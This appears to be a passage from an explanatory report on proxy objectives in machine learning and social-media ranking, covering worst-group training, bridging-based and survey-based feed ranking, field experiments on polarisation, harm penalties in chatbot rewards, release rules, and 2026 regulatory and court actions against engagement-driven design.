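A large network can fit every training example. The average loss and the worst group's loss are then both close to zero, so worst-group training has little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group training helped much more when they stopped it early, before the network had memorised the data.

The experiments used three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples. In one, waterbirds usually appeared against water and land birds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In another, few of the blond people were men. The third was to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, and words such as "never" were a misleading clue.

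| Task | Accuracy | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | Average | 97.3% | 97.4% | 93.2% |
| Bird type | Worst group | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | Average | 94.8% | 94.7% | 91.8% |
| Hair colour | Worst group | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Average | 82.5% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Sentence pairs | Worst group | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

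Compared with ordinary training, the method in the last column raises the worst group's accuracy by 12 to 47 points and lowers average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On the image tasks, early stopping alone, with the ordinary objective, cut the worst group's accuracy to 6.7% for birds and 25.0% for hair. Used instead of early stopping, a strong penalty on large parameters worked about as well on the two image tasks but did not help on the sentences.

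Small groups still need a separate test. In one of the bird models, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. The amount added for a group of 100 is therefore ten times the amount added for a group of 10,000.

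### Simpler methods and newer evidence

A team can also balance the data. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which would leave 224 of the 4,795 bird images. Deep feature reweighting wastes less data because it keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer on balanced examples.

No single method was best everywhere in recent comparisons. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared worst-group training and deep feature reweighting with methods that use explanations of a model's decisions to correct its shortcuts. The explanation-based methods had the largest gains in most settings, though gains varied widely. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) tested a different set of robustness methods on images and human preference data. The best choice depended on the dataset,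 the metric and the rule for selecting the final model. A sensible approach is to start with the method that needs the fewest resources and compare it with at least one other on the system's own data.

Missing group labels are less of an obstacle to training than they used to be. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), a method that inferred the groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.57%, averaged over five tabular datasets. The same method reached 73.66% with true labels, and standard worst-group training with true labels reached 71.79%. Checking the result still requires true labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group information to choose the final version, including those designed to train without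 it.

An improvement for a group may also hold only for the members of that group in the test data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one competing method had slightly better worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs than the paper's own method. When the researchers changed the make-up of the minority group, that competing method's accuracy dropped by about 34.7%.

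Worst-group accuracy is itself an unstable proxy for fair treatment. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) shows that it tends to fall as the number of groups grows. Suppose every group has a true accuracy of 80% and 100 test examples. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 76% with four groups and 70% with a hundred, by chance alone. A team can therefore make the same model look less fair by defining more groups, or fairer by merging them. The paper suggests looking at the few worst groups instead of just one. Even equal accuracy across groups would not guarantee equal false positive rates, because fairness measures can conflict, as the COMPAS dispute showed.

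### Changing what a feed rewards

Feeds usually need a different reward, because an engagement objective that serves every group equally well could still promote provocative posts to all of them. In survey-based ranking, the platform asks some users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict the answer for everyone else, and adds the weighted prediction to the post's score.

In the earlier passport example, the useful post scored 0.20 and the provocative one 0.54 when a reply counted as much as ten likes. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance of a "yes" to the survey question for the useful post and a 20% chance for the provocative one. With a survey weight of 1, the scores become 0.90 and 0.74, so the useful post wins, but it would lose with any weight below 0.68. Adding a survey term is therefore little evidence that the ranking has improved unless the platform discloses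 the term's weight.

The prediction is a proxy for a survey answer, which is itself a proxy for what the post was worth to the person. Some people will approve of posts they think they ought to like, and those who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. The platform can check for that difference by paying a random sample of users to answer and comparing their replies with the usual ones. It also needs to watch for side effects, since the stated-preference feed in the Twitter study showed people fewer tweets from the other political side.

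Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide like. One simple version scores a post by its approval in whichever group likes it less.

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 70% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Advice for flood victims | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

If the two sides are equal in number, ranking by average approval puts the attack first, while bridging puts the advice first. Bridging applies the logic of worst-group training to posts and has similar drawbacks. Somebody has to choose which divide to bridge, and a ranking that reconciles left and right may not account for a religious minority that both sides dislike. Bridging would also push down a well-documented report of corruption if supporters of the accused politician didn't want to read it.

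### Field experiments on real feeds

Outside researchers can test such rankings without a platform's help by using a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. In an experiment published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used this method to move polarising posts down in people's X feeds for ten days. The gap between users' feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

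Stray and colleagues then ran a much longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 American desktop users to the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives.

| Alternative ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging up | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
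| Bridging up, toxic down | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

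Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the experiment reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

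The effect on engagement depended on the platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X shows that departing from a platform's ranking doesn't always reduce engagement. X wouldn't necessarily earn more, though, because desktop minutes are only a proxy for revenue.

The benefit is small and the evidence for it is moderately strong. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and only polarisation, user experience and time spent changed significantly. If the ten outcomes were independent and the rankings had no real effect, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing the 5% significance test that the polarisation result passed. But all five rankings changed polarisation in the same direction, and the size of the change is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The rankings had no detectable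 effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, so the study doesn't show that reducing polarisation this way also reduces support for violence.

Users' reported experiences also got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of adding news and challenging stereotypes. The ranking that moved toxic posts down did not significantly worsen reported experiences, so it looks like the best of the five to try next.

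Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, including on phones, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. That may be right, but they would also have a reason to write posts that the software wrongly scores as compassionate. The experiment could not test either possibility, because nobody was writing posts to do well in the new rankings. A platform that adopted one of these rankings would need to keep asking people whether highly ranked posts were constructive.

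### Putting a price on harm

When an objective leaves out a harm altogether, the developer can subtract it:

reward = engagement − λ × recorded harm

Suppose version A of a chatbot scores 100 for engagement and has 2 harmful conversations per thousand, while version B scores 110 and has 5. A gets the higher reward if λ, the weight on harm, is above 10/3, so the developer has to decide whether avoiding one harmful conversation per thousand is worth more than 3.3 points of engagement. Leaving harm out of the reward is the same as setting λ to zero, so B would score higher.

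Errors in measuring harm can matter more than the choice of λ. If the developer's software detects both of A's harmful conversations but only 2 of B's 5, the recorded harm is equal and B scores higher at every λ. Training with a penalty can also favour harmful behaviour that the software misses. The developer should have people read a random sample of the conversations that the software passed, with extra samples from users who may be vulnerable.

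A fixed cap, such as 3 harmful conversations per thousand, removes the need to decide how much weight to give harm. It has the same weakness, though, because B would pass. It also gives no reward for reducing harm further once a version is under the cap.

### Limits and release rules

Some safeguards don't change the objective but restrict how a company uses it. There is little direct evidence of how well they work, because companies rarely publish their failures and there seems to be no controlled comparison of release rules. The case for them is based on individual incidents, laboratory results and arithmetic.

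One remedy is to cap how far a model is optimised. In laboratory tests, a penalty for moving far from the starting model kept the true score from falling much. The evidence for Meta's limit on win rates is a single failed release. A cap is only as reliable as the measurement used to set it, and a team should set it again for each new model or reward.

A wellbeing survey can show that a proxy has gone wrong only if nobody is optimising for the survey's results, so they should be kept out of training. Choosing between versions by their survey results is also optimisation, and it favours versions that scored well by chance. The team should therefore survey a new sample of users on the chosen version before trusting the result.

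A **long-run holdout** is a randomly chosen group that keeps the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a one-week A/B test can miss the eventual effect, as it would have with Facebook's extra notifications.

Holdouts need to be large when effects are small. Detecting a change of 0.027 standard deviations with a single survey, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, takes about 21,500 answers from each group. If one person in 20 responds, the platform must invite 430,000 people per group. A big platform has enough users for this and a start-up doesn't, although surveying the same people before and after the change reduces the number needed. Like other comparisons between users of one platform, a holdout won't reveal a change in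 what people post.

OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns block a release after its testers' unease about the GPT-4o update proved justified, but we can't tell from one case how often such warnings are wrong. Suppose that 10 of 200 releases are harmful, and that testers object to 8 of these and to 19 of the 190 harmless ones. Of their 27 objections, 19 would be false alarms. That many would be tolerable if each objection led to two weeks of targeted testing, but probably not if it cancelled the release.

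Before anyone sees the engagement figures, the company should decide who can block a release and what evidence is needed to lift the block. It should also record each objection and what happened afterwards, because testers' judgement is also a proxy for harm, and nobody can tell how accurate it is without those records.

### What regulators and courts have decided

Fines and damages can make a company take account of harms that its objective leaves out. By December 2026, authorities in the European Union and the United States had acted against designs that encourage heavy use. However, the US actions had not forced a platform to change what its ranking maximises, and the EU findings were still preliminary.

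The European Commission made its findings under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law, partly because infinite scrolling could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok, which called the findings meritless, could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*).

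A further finding, on 6 November, concerns the feed's objective most directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers this especially risky for minors and vulnerable adults.

American courts have gone further in awarding damages than in ordering design changes. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports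 that YouTube did the same.

New Mexico's lawyer argued that Meta built its algorithms to produce "engagement and time spent for kids", CBS News reported. A jury imposed a $375 million penalty in March. In August a judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish 567 million fund*. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for reducing the harm, but refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports. According to AskFuzz's *Meta faces 567m penalty over teen mental health harms*, a summary of a Reuters report, the judge refused because a redesign would likely conflict with free-speech law and with Section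 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post.

The New Mexico order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month and requires warnings, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Meta said it would appeal. These rulings decide legal responsibility on the evidence in each case, but experiments are still needed to separate the effect of a ranking objective from that of notifications, infinite scrolling or the posts themselves.

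The largest outcome so far is a settlement. On 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial, Meta agreed with more than 50 attorneys general to pay up to about $17 billion and change its products for teenagers. It admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
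- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m.
- hidden counts of likes and reactions
- the option of a feed that is not personalised
- an independent auditor with wide access to Meta's data and staff

Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the deal with 29 states the same day. Most of Meta's duties under the deal last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Other plaintiffs can still sue, and in October Meta settled with a teenager during another trial, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports.

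The settlement limits teenagers' time on the feed but leaves the feed's default objective in place. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that teenagers have to opt in to the feed without an engagement algorithm. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote a Stanford researcher who criticizes the settlement for not dealing with infinite scrolling. But Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers doubt a court could have imposed even these terms without Meta's consent.

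Hours of use are also a proxy. A two-hour limit counts an hour of talking to friends the same as an hour of automatic scrolling, and Meta could comply while making the permitted two hours more compulsive. Teenagers could also move to another app. The settlement partly addresses this, because about $5 billion of the payment and a stricter one-hour limit depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms.

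The auditor checks whether Meta carries out the terms, but Meta could comply fully without making any teenager better off. Bansal and Hendrix also quote a researcher who expects the full audit reports to stay confidential, although JURIST reports that the public will get summaries. A better test would track teenagers' sleep, mood and total screen time across all apps, starting before the limits take effect, and compare the results with those for teenagers in places the settlement doesn't cover. It should also count how many teenagers choose the non-personalised feed, because the feed can't have had much effect if almost nobody uses it.
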